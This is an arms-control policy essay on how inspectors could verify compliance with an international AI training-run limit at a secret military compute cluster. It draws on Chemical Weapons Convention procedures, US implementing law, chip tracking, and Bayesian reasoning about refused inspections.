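At the secret military cluster, nobody has installed recorders, and the inspectorate has no hashes. The government may hand over logs and stored results, but it decides what to include. Inspectors could use recomputation to confirm that a job it presents is genuine, but not that it has presented every job, so recomputation would offer little protection against a banned run the government left out.

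Recomputation might still help the accuser if inspectors found the code, the data and a checkpoint that the host had forgotten to delete. Repeating a few training steps could then show that the checkpoint came from a real training run. But a government with five days to prepare is unlikely to leave a checkpoint behind.

The physical checks are much more reliable. Inspectors can count the servers, identify the chips and follow the cables. If the host claims that the building holds many small, unrelated computers, fast links between all of them would be evidence against that. Power records are less useful, partly because inspectors have no declared use to compare them with. Harack and colleagues expect a state's own intelligence to reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not reliably what the chips compute.

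Some of the best evidence may come from outside the inspected site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their working lives.

Random sampling could also help expose the secret cluster. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If the cluster's 10,000 chips came from a batch of 2 million, they would make up 0.5 percent of it. An inspectorate that picked 600 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and asked to see each chip would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from the cluster. The registered owner would then have to produce that chip or explain where it went.

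Some owners would have innocent explanations for missing chips, because chips break and companies resell them. Inspectors also couldn't work out from a missing chip which base to search. But if they found a secret cluster, they could match its serial numbers with the sales records and trace how the government got the chips. The main gap is chips sold before the agreement, since nobody has kept track of them all.

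### When the chips are the breach

If an agreement bans only large training runs, inspectors who find 1,250 undeclared servers have grounds for suspicion but have not found a breach. The government can say that the chips were used for something else, and the inspectors have almost no way to check. A violation would be much easier to establish if the agreement also banned keeping undeclared chips.

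Whether an undeclared server is itself a violation depends on how the parties write the agreement. Baker and colleagues consider searching for undeclared clusters essential to verification, because a cheat could use them for banned work. They note that an undeclared server can still comply with the rules on its use, but suggest that an agreement could make declaration a condition of compliance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

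Under a rule like that, three of the servers at the base would be enough to prove a violation. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the weights, so the host could keep them secret by covering every screen and keeping every file closed. Deleting data wouldn't destroy the evidence, and moving the servers out unseen would be hard.

The rule would also give honest governments a reason to declare their clusters. If only the training run were illegal, a government could hide a cluster at little risk and decide later what to do with it. Because the rule makes hiding the cluster illegal, the government would risk being caught breaking it from the first day, even if it never trained a model.

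One objection is that this would punish governments for harmless computing. A cluster that sifts intercepted messages may be no threat to the agreement, and its owner may have good reasons to keep it secret. Governments might refuse to join, or insist on exempting military sites. A broad exemption would defeat the purpose, because a government could then conduct a banned run on any military base. A better compromise would be to require governments to declare every large cluster but let them keep the details of lawful military work confidential.

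The parties would also need to define which chips count. Export controls already distinguish AI chips from others, but manufacturers keep introducing new models, and people can combine weaker chips. A limit in H100-equivalents partly addresses these problems because it is based on performance. It would still need regular updates as better training methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

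A very low limit will catch some honest mistakes. A university might forget to report three servers in a laboratory, and nobody should treat that like a hidden building with 1,250 servers. The agreement could let owners correct small omissions without penalty and reserve serious consequences for clusters large enough to complete a banned run within a set time, such as a year. About 80 chips, or ten servers, could do that at 40 percent of their rated speed. New members would also need time to declare the clusters they already had. A deadline like the Convention's 30 days would make it much harder for a government to claim afterward that it had overlooked a 10-megawatt building.

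## Classified workloads and the limits of national law

Even if an agreement made the undeclared servers on the base a violation in themselves, inspectors would still have to get in to count them. The government would object that the building holds military secrets, and it might be right. It may want to hide that the cluster exists, what it is for, and when it is busy. The accuser must already suspect that the cluster exists, since it named the building. Job logs or a careless answer could reveal the cluster's purpose. Timing is easier to overlook, but if power records showed that the cluster ran at full load on two nights in March, a rival might work out which military operations it was supporting.

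### Whether security can justify keeping inspectors out

The treaty's main rule on this is paragraph 41 of Part X, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It requires the host to provide the greatest degree of access but makes allowances for national security and constitutional limits on searches, as long as the host doesn't use them to conceal a breach. Governments could read these allowances in two ways.

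On a narrow reading, a host can use these clauses to limit what inspectors see, even by shrouding every rack and admitting one inspector at a time, but not to keep them off the site. The security right exists only under managed access, which is a way of negotiating access rather than refusing it. Under the neighbouring paragraphs, the host "shall provide access", and a final deadline applies "in any case".

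On a broad reading, the host may do whatever is necessary to protect its secrets, including refusing access when nothing less is enough. The paragraph doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the host will claim that right. The clause on constitutional obligations supports this reading better than the clause on security does. If a judge won't issue a warrant for a private building, the greatest degree of access that the constitution allows may be no access at all.

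The narrow reading seems right for a government's own base, where no private owner's rights are involved. But under either reading, the ban on concealing a breach does little to help inspectors in practice. It applies only to guilty hosts, and inspectors can't tell whether a host is guilty until they have been inside. A government hiding a banned run can cite the same code-breaking secrets as one that really has them.

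An AI agreement could reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of access that no security claim can override, such as a count of the AI chips in every room, and letting the host cover everything else.

### Who admits inspectors in the United States

Congress wrote the Convention into national law in 1998, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. The White House's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) makes the State Department the National Authority. The department must give the site's owner written notice, at a time it chooses, with "all appropriate evidence or reasons" supplied by the state requesting the inspection. A requesting state with an informant at the site should therefore leave out of its request any details that could identify the informant.

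The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) escorts inspectors only at private sites, because its *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* exclude US government facilities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defined these as facilities that the government owns or leases, including those run by contractors. If the two example clusters were American, BIS would escort inspectors at the commercial one, and the armed forces would presumably do so at the base. The US Navy has standing instructions on preparing for challenge inspections without compromising national security information.

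Private and government sites would be harder to tell apart for AI, because armed forces can rent computing from a company. If the military leased 200 of the 1,250 servers in a commercial building, it might be unclear who should host the inspectors. An agreement would need to settle this in advance, because the two agencies could otherwise spend the first day arguing about it.

An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies don't fear fines for unrelated problems. According to the U.S. Code, the President should give great weight to any risk to national security or "economic well-being" when deciding whether to object to an inspector. No court can review the objection. In an AI inspection, these risks could be grounds for objecting to almost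 any foreign engineer who knows how to train a large model.

Inspectors began visiting the American military's declared chemical sites in June 1997, after many of the sites had held mock inspections, according to *Site Preparations for On-Site Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (Jillisky and Shemwell, 1998). Disputes still arose over access and equipment, but the two sides generally resolved them. However, these sites had time to prepare, while staff at a secret cluster might have only a few days.

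### Warrants and samples

Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a private site may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". For a challenge inspection, the government must then obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough, and the government mainly has to show that the OPCW chose the site properly.

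The U.S. Senate (1997) made these warrants a condition of ratifying the treaty. Opponents had argued that inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* called the warrant rule a compromise that two Republican senators had forced on the Clinton administration. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, a witness found the constitutional case against warrantless inspections powerful.

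A warrant hearing could protect an AI company from a frivolous accusation better than the Executive Council would. The Council would probably not block the weak request described earlier, which rested on one weekend's power use, but a judge might well find that it lacks probable cause.

A sound accusation could fail in the same way. The Convention lets the accuser withhold secret intelligence, and the judge can't consider what is withheld. The host government also applies for the warrant, normally at a hearing where nobody argues the other side. If it wanted the inspection to fail, it could present a weak case and then blame the judge. An AI agreement could let the accuser or the inspectorate send evidence directly to the court.

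A warrant must also list the documents, data and computers that inspectors may examine. Unless the Convention requires it, inspections may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel or research data. Chemical inspectors can usually manage without these. In a data center, billing records help show who used which chips, and "research data" could include training logs, code and checkpoints. An AI law that copied these exclusions could rule out most of the useful evidence.

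The United States doesn't allow inspectors' samples to leave the country for analysis. Amy Smithson criticised this rule in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998. She expected inspectors to need outside laboratories only rarely, but thought that in those cases the laboratories' analysis might be crucial in showing whether a country had cheated.

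For AI, the equivalent of a sample would be a copy of some logs or of a chip's memory. A ban on sending copies abroad would do little harm if the work could be rerun in a sealed room at the site. But it would rule out a shared verification center in a neutral country, which is one form the center proposed by Harack and colleagues could take.

The Senate also added a penalty for leaks. If an OPCW employee reveals an American company's secrets and causes a financial loss, the organisation can lose half of the yearly US contribution unless it waives the employee's legal immunity or the company is satisfied in some other way. The loss would be about €8.5 million this year, which might make an inspectorate more careful but is very little compared with the value of a leading AI model.

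### The President's power to refuse

The government presumably needs no warrant to enter its own base, but the U.S. Code lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. This power covers private buildings as well as military ones. The provision was still in the Code's official text in November 2025. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to decide whether to refuse one.

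While Congress was still considering the law, Smithson argued that this power "directly contradicts" the American commitment to accept inspections anywhere at any time, and that other countries would copy it to refuse American requests. She noted that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules. By her account, the members of Congress who objected to those rules feared that inspections would expose military and business secrets, which she thought the treaty already protected.

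Defenders of the President's power to refuse an inspection can point out that any refusal must be consistent with "the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so the President couldn't lawfully use it to hide a stock of nerve gas. They could also argue that any government would turn inspectors away from its most sensitive site, whatever it had promised.

Smithson has the better argument. Paragraph 41 never mentions refusing a request, and the American law doesn't require the President to offer the inspectors anything in return. The power to refuse is also hard to reconcile with the U.S. Senate's conditions. The Senate declared that the treaty serves American interests only if every member complies strictly, and it wanted yearly reports on what the United States had done to "initiate challenge inspections" of violators. Other governments are unlikely to accept an inspection that the United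 States could refuse.

A similar law for AI would let the President keep inspectors out of both example clusters, since a leading company's model weights could easily count as a national security interest. China would then have good reason to adopt the same rule. The parties should therefore exchange their draft implementing laws before the agreement takes effect, and refuse to ratify it if either law contains a general power to turn inspectors away.

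### Six ways to handle a classified cluster

Governments are more likely to give up that power if inspectors can check a classified cluster without learning its secrets. The table compares six approaches, including leaving military sites out of the agreement.

| Approach | What inspectors learn | What the host risks | How a cheating host could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspectors | Potentially everything, though they report only an answer | An inspector passes on what they saw | It clears only friendly people, or shows them false logs |
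| Demonstration by the host | What the cluster can do now | Speed and power use of a secret program | It stages a harmless job |
| Trusted machine that stays on the base | "Yes", "no" or "cannot tell" | A rival's equipment handles secret data | It leaves the banned run out of the records |
| Limits on size or connections | Number of chips and how they connect | Military capacity and a hint of the purpose | It changes the wiring before or after the visit |
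| Switching chips off under seal | That the chips have stopped working | Loss of the cluster when it needs it | It loses evidence in the shutdown and trains elsewhere |
| Exempting military sites | Nothing | Its rival gets the same exemption | It carries out the banned run on a base |

### Clearing inspectors or staging a demonstration

A security clearance can take months, so the host would have to vet inspectors before anyone made an accusation. Finding inspectors both sides trust would also be hard, since the United States and China would each suspect those from the other's allies.

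Even a fully cleared inspector would be of limited use at the secret cluster. They could read every log, but without hashes recorded earlier they couldn't tell whether the logs were genuine. The host would reveal its most sensitive work without disproving the allegation. A cleared inspector would be more useful if they walked through the rooms that the rest of the team can't enter and checked for hidden servers.

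A demonstration exposes much less. For example, a host that says the cluster sifts intercepted messages could run the same program on invented messages while inspectors watch the power meter. The host can propose this kind of demonstration at any stage of the inspection, and the team must at least consider it.

By itself, a demonstration reveals almost nothing about what the chips did in March. It becomes more useful if the accuser has thermal images from that time. If the program draws four megawatts and the images suggest that the cluster was using nearly ten, the host would need to account for the difference. The accuser should keep the images to itself until the demonstration is over, because the host could otherwise adjust the program to match them.

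### A machine that stays on the base

The sealed room that repeats samples of a cluster's work could also operate on a military base, but its equipment could never leave, because the host couldn't be sure that no secret data remained in memory. Inspectors therefore couldn't take the equipment home to check it for tampering. Instead, they could choose one machine at random to do the work, as proposed for warhead detectors, and dismantle the others. The host would destroy the chosen machine afterward.

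In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues list parts of such a system that engineers still have to develop, including small clusters that both sides can guard and enclosures that reveal any attempt to open a server.

A harder problem is that the cluster's lawful work may not be AI. Baker and colleagues treat checks on non-AI work in AI data centers as a separate topic, with its own appendix. To check a secret missile simulation against power readings, inspectors would have to estimate how much power is needed by a program that nobody outside the military has seen. They also couldn't dismiss the simulation as implausible work for a defence ministry.

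The type of chip can hint at whether a host is describing its classified work truthfully. Many physics simulations need 64-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A defence ministry that said it had bought 10,000 H100s mainly for such simulations would need to explain why it chose that chip. The chip type wouldn't help inspectors test a host's claim that it was sifting messages, because that work may use AI.

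Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may have to cover even very secret military uses of AI. They are much more optimistic about verifying data centers than weapons that use AI, which they think inspectors could check only to a limited extent even after five years of serious preparation. A computing cluster on a military base may therefore be easier to verify than the drones it supports.

They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Inspectors would then not have to walk past aircraft hangars or weapons stores, but the work running on the chips would be just as secret.

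### Limiting the connections

A host can't claim that 10,000 chips are too few for a banned run. But if it had split them into the poorly connected groups of 128 described earlier, it might be able to show that no group could have finished one within the period covered by the allegation. Even at its full rated 8-bit speed, a group would need about 46 days, three times as long as that period.

Inspectors could check this without asking what the cluster is for. But the seals on the cables would have to date from before March, so this method can't clear the secret cluster in the example, though it could make future secret clusters easier to declare.

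Slow links would hamper some military work, especially large simulations that need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. They would hamper message sifting much less, because separate groups of chips can process different messages. A host with both kinds of work could keep a small, fully connected cluster for the simulations and accept closer checks on it.

### Switching the chips off

Switching the chips off would prevent a banned run from finishing while the two sides argue, though it wouldn't reveal what the chips had been used for. The host would cut the power, and the inspectors would seal the switches and watch them with cameras.

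At $2 per chip-hour, 84 hours without the cluster would cost the government about $1.7 million in lost computing. The military consequences could be far more serious. If an accusation were enough to shut down an intelligence cluster for several days, a government might accuse a rival just before attacking it. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring a shutdown only if the host refuses managed access.

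Before cutting the power, the host would also have to make a sealed copy of the chips' memory. For 10,000 H100s, that comes to about 800 terabytes, which would fit on 29 large hard drives.

### Exempting military sites

The Convention has no general exemption for military sites, and neither does the main proposal for AI in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that proposal, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow fewer inspections, which a military host would presumably welcome.

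They see secret projects run by member governments as one of the main threats to their agreement. In 2025 they thought large secret AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments recognised what was at stake. That is a good reason to settle the rule early, because a government without a secret cluster gives up much less by promising never to build one.

The damage an exemption would do depends on the limit for training runs. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, an exempt cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about 70 hours. With a limit of 10^27, the highest among the proposals that give a figure, the same cluster would need about eight years at 40 percent of its rated speed, or 19 months at full 8-bit speed. An agreement with such a high limit could tolerate one small military cluster if inspectors could confirm its size.

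The exemption would become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the cluster could produce in about two months a model that would have taken it 19 months at the start. The run would stay under the FLOP limit, but the model would be as capable as those the negotiators meant to ban. To keep up, the parties would have to cut the exemption from 10,000 chips to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

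A better bargain would be the compromise suggested earlier, in which governments declare every large cluster but keep the details of military work confidential. Each government would also let inspectors seal the wiring and accept a visit if someone suspected the seals had failed. Its rivals would learn roughly how much computing it had, which they may already know from satellites and chip sales. In return, it could reasonably demand the same information from them.

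## What a report can conclude when access was limited

Suppose the great power lets inspectors onto its base, covers everything except the racks, and ends the visit after 84 hours. Under the Convention, the inspectors then have to report what they learned, and other governments have to decide separately what it means.

### From the site to the Council

The preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return and goes to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the secretariat. The secretariat should accept these requests "wherever possible", but it makes the final decision. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection, and under Article IX of the treaty,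 as published by the OPCW, it goes to every member state.

The host can ask for deletions only after the accuser has read the preliminary report. Inspectors must leave out anything irrelevant and, if necessary, put sensitive facts into a less sensitive form, but they do this without the host's comments. A sentence about how an AI company divides its training among thousands of chips could reach a rival government about two weeks before the company's own government could object.

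The detailed evidence goes into an appendix that stays in the secretariat, so most governments see only a general summary. An AI agreement could go further and limit both reports to the inspectors' answers to the agreed list of questions, plus a description of the access they had. The host would then have little reason to ask for deletions. But governments would have to accept a "yes" or "no" without seeing the evidence, which they would do only if they trusted the method before the inspection began.

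### Who decides what the facts mean

The final report must contain the team's factual findings. It must also assess how much access and cooperation the host gave and how far this allowed the team to carry out its mandate. Without this assessment, a host could deny inspectors access and then truthfully announce that they had found nothing.

The inspectors leave the question of guilt to the Council, which considers whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The accuser and the inspected state may both take part in this review.

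Facts and judgements may be hard to separate in an AI case. Suppose the inspectors estimate that a run used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 0.2 × 10^24. They should report that range, which spans the limit. The parties should decide before any inspection whether a breach requires the whole range to be above the limit or only the best estimate, because afterwards each side will prefer the rule that suits it.

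Under the Convention, a finding of breach is much harder to get than an inspection. The Council appears to need its usual two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes, to find a breach. Fourteen members could therefore block a finding by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The treaty bars the requesting and inspected states from voting on whether to stop an inspection, but it has no such rule for the Council's review afterwards, so an inspected state with a seat on the Council could apparently be one of the 14.

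If the Council finds a breach, it can ask the state to correct it by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Conference of all members can suspend its rights under the treaty, and the most serious cases go to the United Nations. If the Council is deadlocked, every government still has the report and can draw its own conclusions.

A finding of abuse would presumably need 28 votes too. A clean report shouldn't be enough to justify one, since an accuser can have good evidence and still be wrong. The Council would have to consider what the accuser knew when it made the request. By that test, the weak request described earlier, based on one weekend's power use, might look abusive, but 14 members could block the finding by not voting for it.

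### Four outcomes

The table shows how an inspection of each version of the example cluster could end.

| Outcome | Declared commercial cluster | Undeclared military cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Breach shown | Recomputation confirms that the chips used more than 10^24 FLOP to train one model | Inspectors count at least three undeclared AI servers, and the agreement bans keeping them |
| Suspicion cleared | Records that match earlier hashes account for over 96 percent of chip time, and every recomputed sample matches | The racks contain radar computers and no AI chips |
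| Access too limited to tell | Nobody had installed recorders, so a banned run could have filled 19 percent of the period | Inspectors count the servers but get no trustworthy record of what they computed |
| Access refused | The host government keeps inspectors out to protect the company's model weights | The host government keeps inspectors off the base |

One visit can have two of these outcomes. At the base, inspectors might prove that the government kept undeclared chips and still be unable to tell whether it trained anything on them. The report should therefore give a separate answer to each part of the allegation. Otherwise the accuser will cite the hidden chips as proof of the banned run, and the host will claim it was cleared because inspectors couldn't prove the run took place.

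When inspectors had too little access to determine how a company used its chips, the Council needs to know why. A company may have handed over everything the agreement required and still be under suspicion because nobody had installed recorders. That company is not at fault for the missing evidence. Another company may have refused to hand over scheduling logs that it had a duty to keep, which breaks a rule regardless of how it used its chips.

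The Convention's assessment of access could record this difference, but the inspectors would have to describe it in their own words. A standard form would be harder to fudge. For each item the inspectors requested, it could show whether the host provided it, withheld it or never had it, and what the host offered instead.

The form could also show how much a refusal matters. If the host keeps one room closed and it has space for only 40 servers, the 320 chips inside could not have completed a banned run in 15 days, even at their full 8-bit speed. If the inspectors can account for the chips elsewhere in the building, they could clear the host without entering that room. If the closed room had space for 400 servers, they could not rule out a banned run.

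### Whether refusal proves guilt

Many people would take a government's refusal to admit inspectors as proof of guilt, reasoning that an innocent government could settle the matter by letting them in. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to test this inference.

The calculation assumes that, before the refusal, the other governments think there is a 20 percent chance that the host is guilty. It also assumes that guilty hosts refuse 80 percent of the time, and that innocent hosts refuse 40 percent of the time because they have other secrets to protect. These figures are only illustrations, because there are no real cases from which to estimate the rates.

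Now imagine 100 such accusations. Twenty of the hosts are guilty, and 16 of them refuse. Eighty are innocent, and 32 of them refuse. Of the 48 hosts that refuse, only 16 are guilty, which is one third. As a formula:

P(guilty | refusal) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 = 1/3

The refusal is evidence against the host, since it raises the probability of guilt from 20 to 33 percent, but the host is still twice as likely to be innocent.

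If innocent hosts have less to hide and only 10 percent of them refuse, 8 innocent hosts refuse along with the 16 guilty ones, and the probability of guilt after a refusal rises to two thirds. The next table shows this probability for different levels of starting suspicion, still assuming that 80 percent of guilty hosts refuse.

| Share of innocent hosts that refuse | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
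|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 30% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 46% | 80% | 94% |

Good managed access is valuable even when the host never lets anyone in, because it makes a refusal much more incriminating. If inspectors can settle the allegation without seeing the weights or the classified work, an innocent host has little reason to refuse. A government could quite easily explain refusing access to a code-breaking cluster that it had no safe way to show anyone, but a company with recorders and a sealed room already in place would have trouble explaining a refusal.

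However, managed access has to protect secrets without hiding violations. If it is so restrictive that inspectors would rarely find a banned run, guilty hosts would also feel safe letting them in. If refusal rates fell by half for both guilty and innocent hosts, to 40 and 20 percent, the probability of a violation after a refusal would still be one third.

A guilty host is more likely to grant access in an AI inspection than in a chemical weapons inspection, because it can safely open the building once it has wiped its disks. If that lowered the refusal rate of guilty hosts to 40 percent, the same as for innocent ones, a refusal would leave the suspicion unchanged at 20 percent. A rule that treats refusal as proof of guilt would then mostly punish governments with unrelated secrets.

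Arms control researchers have used this kind of reasoning before. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models the inspection of a nuclear weapon as a network of linked probabilities, based on a design from a verification group at AWE, which builds Britain's warheads. The model can include an inspector's judgement that a host would use a fake radioactive source only if the fake was very likely to pass the tests. According to the paper, the model can't cover every possible way of cheating. Council members could use a much simpler version. If each wrote down its own three numbers, they could at least see whether they disagreed about the host's secrets or about how suspicious the host had looked at the start.

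### The difficulty of proving a negative

Inspectors need only one good piece of evidence to prove that a banned run took place. Proving that no such run took place is harder, because they have to account for nearly everything the chips did, and some doubt always remains.

Bayes' rule can show how much limited access weakens a clean result. Suppose an inspection with recorders in place would catch 95 percent of guilty hosts and wrongly accuse 1 percent of innocent ones. If the initial probability of guilt is 20 percent, a clean result lowers it to about 1.2 percent. If access was so limited that the inspection would catch only half of guilty hosts, a clean result lowers it only to about 11 percent. In practice, "cleared" has to mean that the remaining probability of guilt is low enough for other governments to accept.

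How much doubt to accept is a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, gives an example from the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. These figures reflected how much doubt each government thought it should accept, not a seismological calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

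Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects a vicious circle in AI verification. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can add to this fear, because software that detects a banned run in power and network data may also reveal how a company schedules its experiments.

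Opponents of an agreement can exaggerate a real problem. In the nuclear talks, they pointed out that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they relied on the assumptions that made it look easiest. An opponent of an AI agreement could do the same when arguing that a country could hide a training run by splitting it among many small sites.

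Daley proposes testing such scenarios before negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions and independent replication, and publishing the range of uncertainty even when the methods must stay secret. He thinks this would only slow the circle down. He is probably right about secret military clusters, but he may be too pessimistic about declared ones, because some measures, such as storing hashes of old records, increase confidence while revealing very little.

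A clean report also covers only the site that the inspectors visited. Syria declared 26 locations when it joined the Convention, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, with the new government's cooperation, inspectors reached some of the most important suspected sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The clean findings from the 2017 visits to the Barzah research centre may still have been accurate about Barzah. In the same way, a clean report on the example cluster couldn't rule out a second cluster on another base.

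### Acting on an unclear finding

When the evidence is unclear, the Council can respond without ruling on whether a violation occurred. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five responses in order of increasing severity.

The mildest response is to ask the company for an explanation. If one recomputed sample from the commercial cluster doesn't match, the company may be able to show that someone recorded the wrong software version. A standing committee of experts could handle such questions quietly, as similar bodies have done under earlier arms control treaties.

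Inspectors next look more closely at whatever seemed suspicious. In the earlier example, checking 60 servers gave them a 78 percent chance of catching a violation that involved 5 percent of the servers, if each check worked only half the time. Checking 120 servers would raise this to 95 percent without revealing any new type of information. Baker and colleagues add that a closer look takes up the operator's time and causes it trouble, so the operator has a reason to keep good records.

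If a yes or no answer isn't enough, the inspectors could ask for more detail. The answer would have to be far smaller than the model's weights, which take up terabytes, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. People could also examine the records directly, starting with the company's own employees. As a last step, the other side's inspectors might read the code, but the company would then lose much of the secrecy that managed access was meant to protect.

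The fourth response is to switch off some or all of the chips while the investigation continues. At $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day pause would cost the owner of the example cluster about $14.4 million in computing, and the owner would probably lose some customers too. A cheaper option is to install sealed recorders during the inspection and leave them running. The recorders wouldn't cover March, but they would make a second banned run much riskier.

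The most severe response is a partial penalty, or one that applies only with some probability. It is meant to deter a state from spreading a serious violation over several ambiguous incidents. Suppose a government refuses three inspections, and each refusal has a one-third chance of hiding a breach. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one hid a breach is about 70 percent. But they may not be independent. If the government refused each time to protect the same code-breaking program, all three refusals have the same innocent explanation, and the Council learns little from the third that it didn't learn from the first.

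A penalty at this stage would fall on many innocent hosts. The Council should therefore try every response that could produce more evidence before it imposes one. After a refusal, it might offer the host a less intrusive inspection, such as a count of the chips behind shrouds. An innocent government would have less reason to refuse that offer, so a second refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation.

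### How quickly a ruling has to come

The example cluster, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, could complete ten more banned runs in the 30 days that the Convention allows for the final report. Scher and colleagues try to speed up the process in the disputes article of their draft treaty.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the concern | No deadline | 36 hours |
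| Accused state answers it | 10 days | 5 days |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team's return | No deadline |
| Draft report to the host | 20 days after the inspection | No deadline |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | No deadline |
| Council's ruling | No deadline | No deadline |

The proposed AI treaty cuts the Convention's 10-day deadline to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and according to the proposal even five may be too long. But its articles on inspections and disputes set no deadlines for anything after the inspectors arrive. The inspection article also doesn't require inspectors to assess how much access they had, so the Council would have to judge that itself before deciding whether a report that found no violation was evidence of compliance.

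The missing deadlines matter more in their draft than they would in the Convention. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the "protective actions" described earlier, such as military strikes. A party may also take protective actions without waiting for the Council. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough to persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but a government has less reason to wait if it doesn't know whether the ruling will take a week or six months.

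Under the first set of assumptions in the Bayes example, if governments treated a refusal as credible evidence of a violation and attacked every host that refused, two out of three attacks would hit an innocent state. An agreement that permits attacks should at least state that a refusal alone doesn't justify one.

Daley points out that inspectors who detect a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning". Even an instant ruling would come too late to stop that run, though it could still deter the next one.

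An AI inspectorate could probably report much faster than the OPCW. If the report contains only a few agreed answers, the host doesn't need weeks to check it for secrets. The OPCW's team at Delft handed over its report on the fifth day of the exercise. Three large server processors could rerun thousands of customer requests in about a day. An agreement might therefore require the answers within three days of the end of the inspection, the host's comments within two more, and a Council vote by the tenth day. The cluster could still complete three more banned runs before the vote, so the sealed recorders should stay in place until then. A base that refused entry would have no recorders, so the other governments would have to rely on satellites to see whether the building was still drawing ten megawatts.
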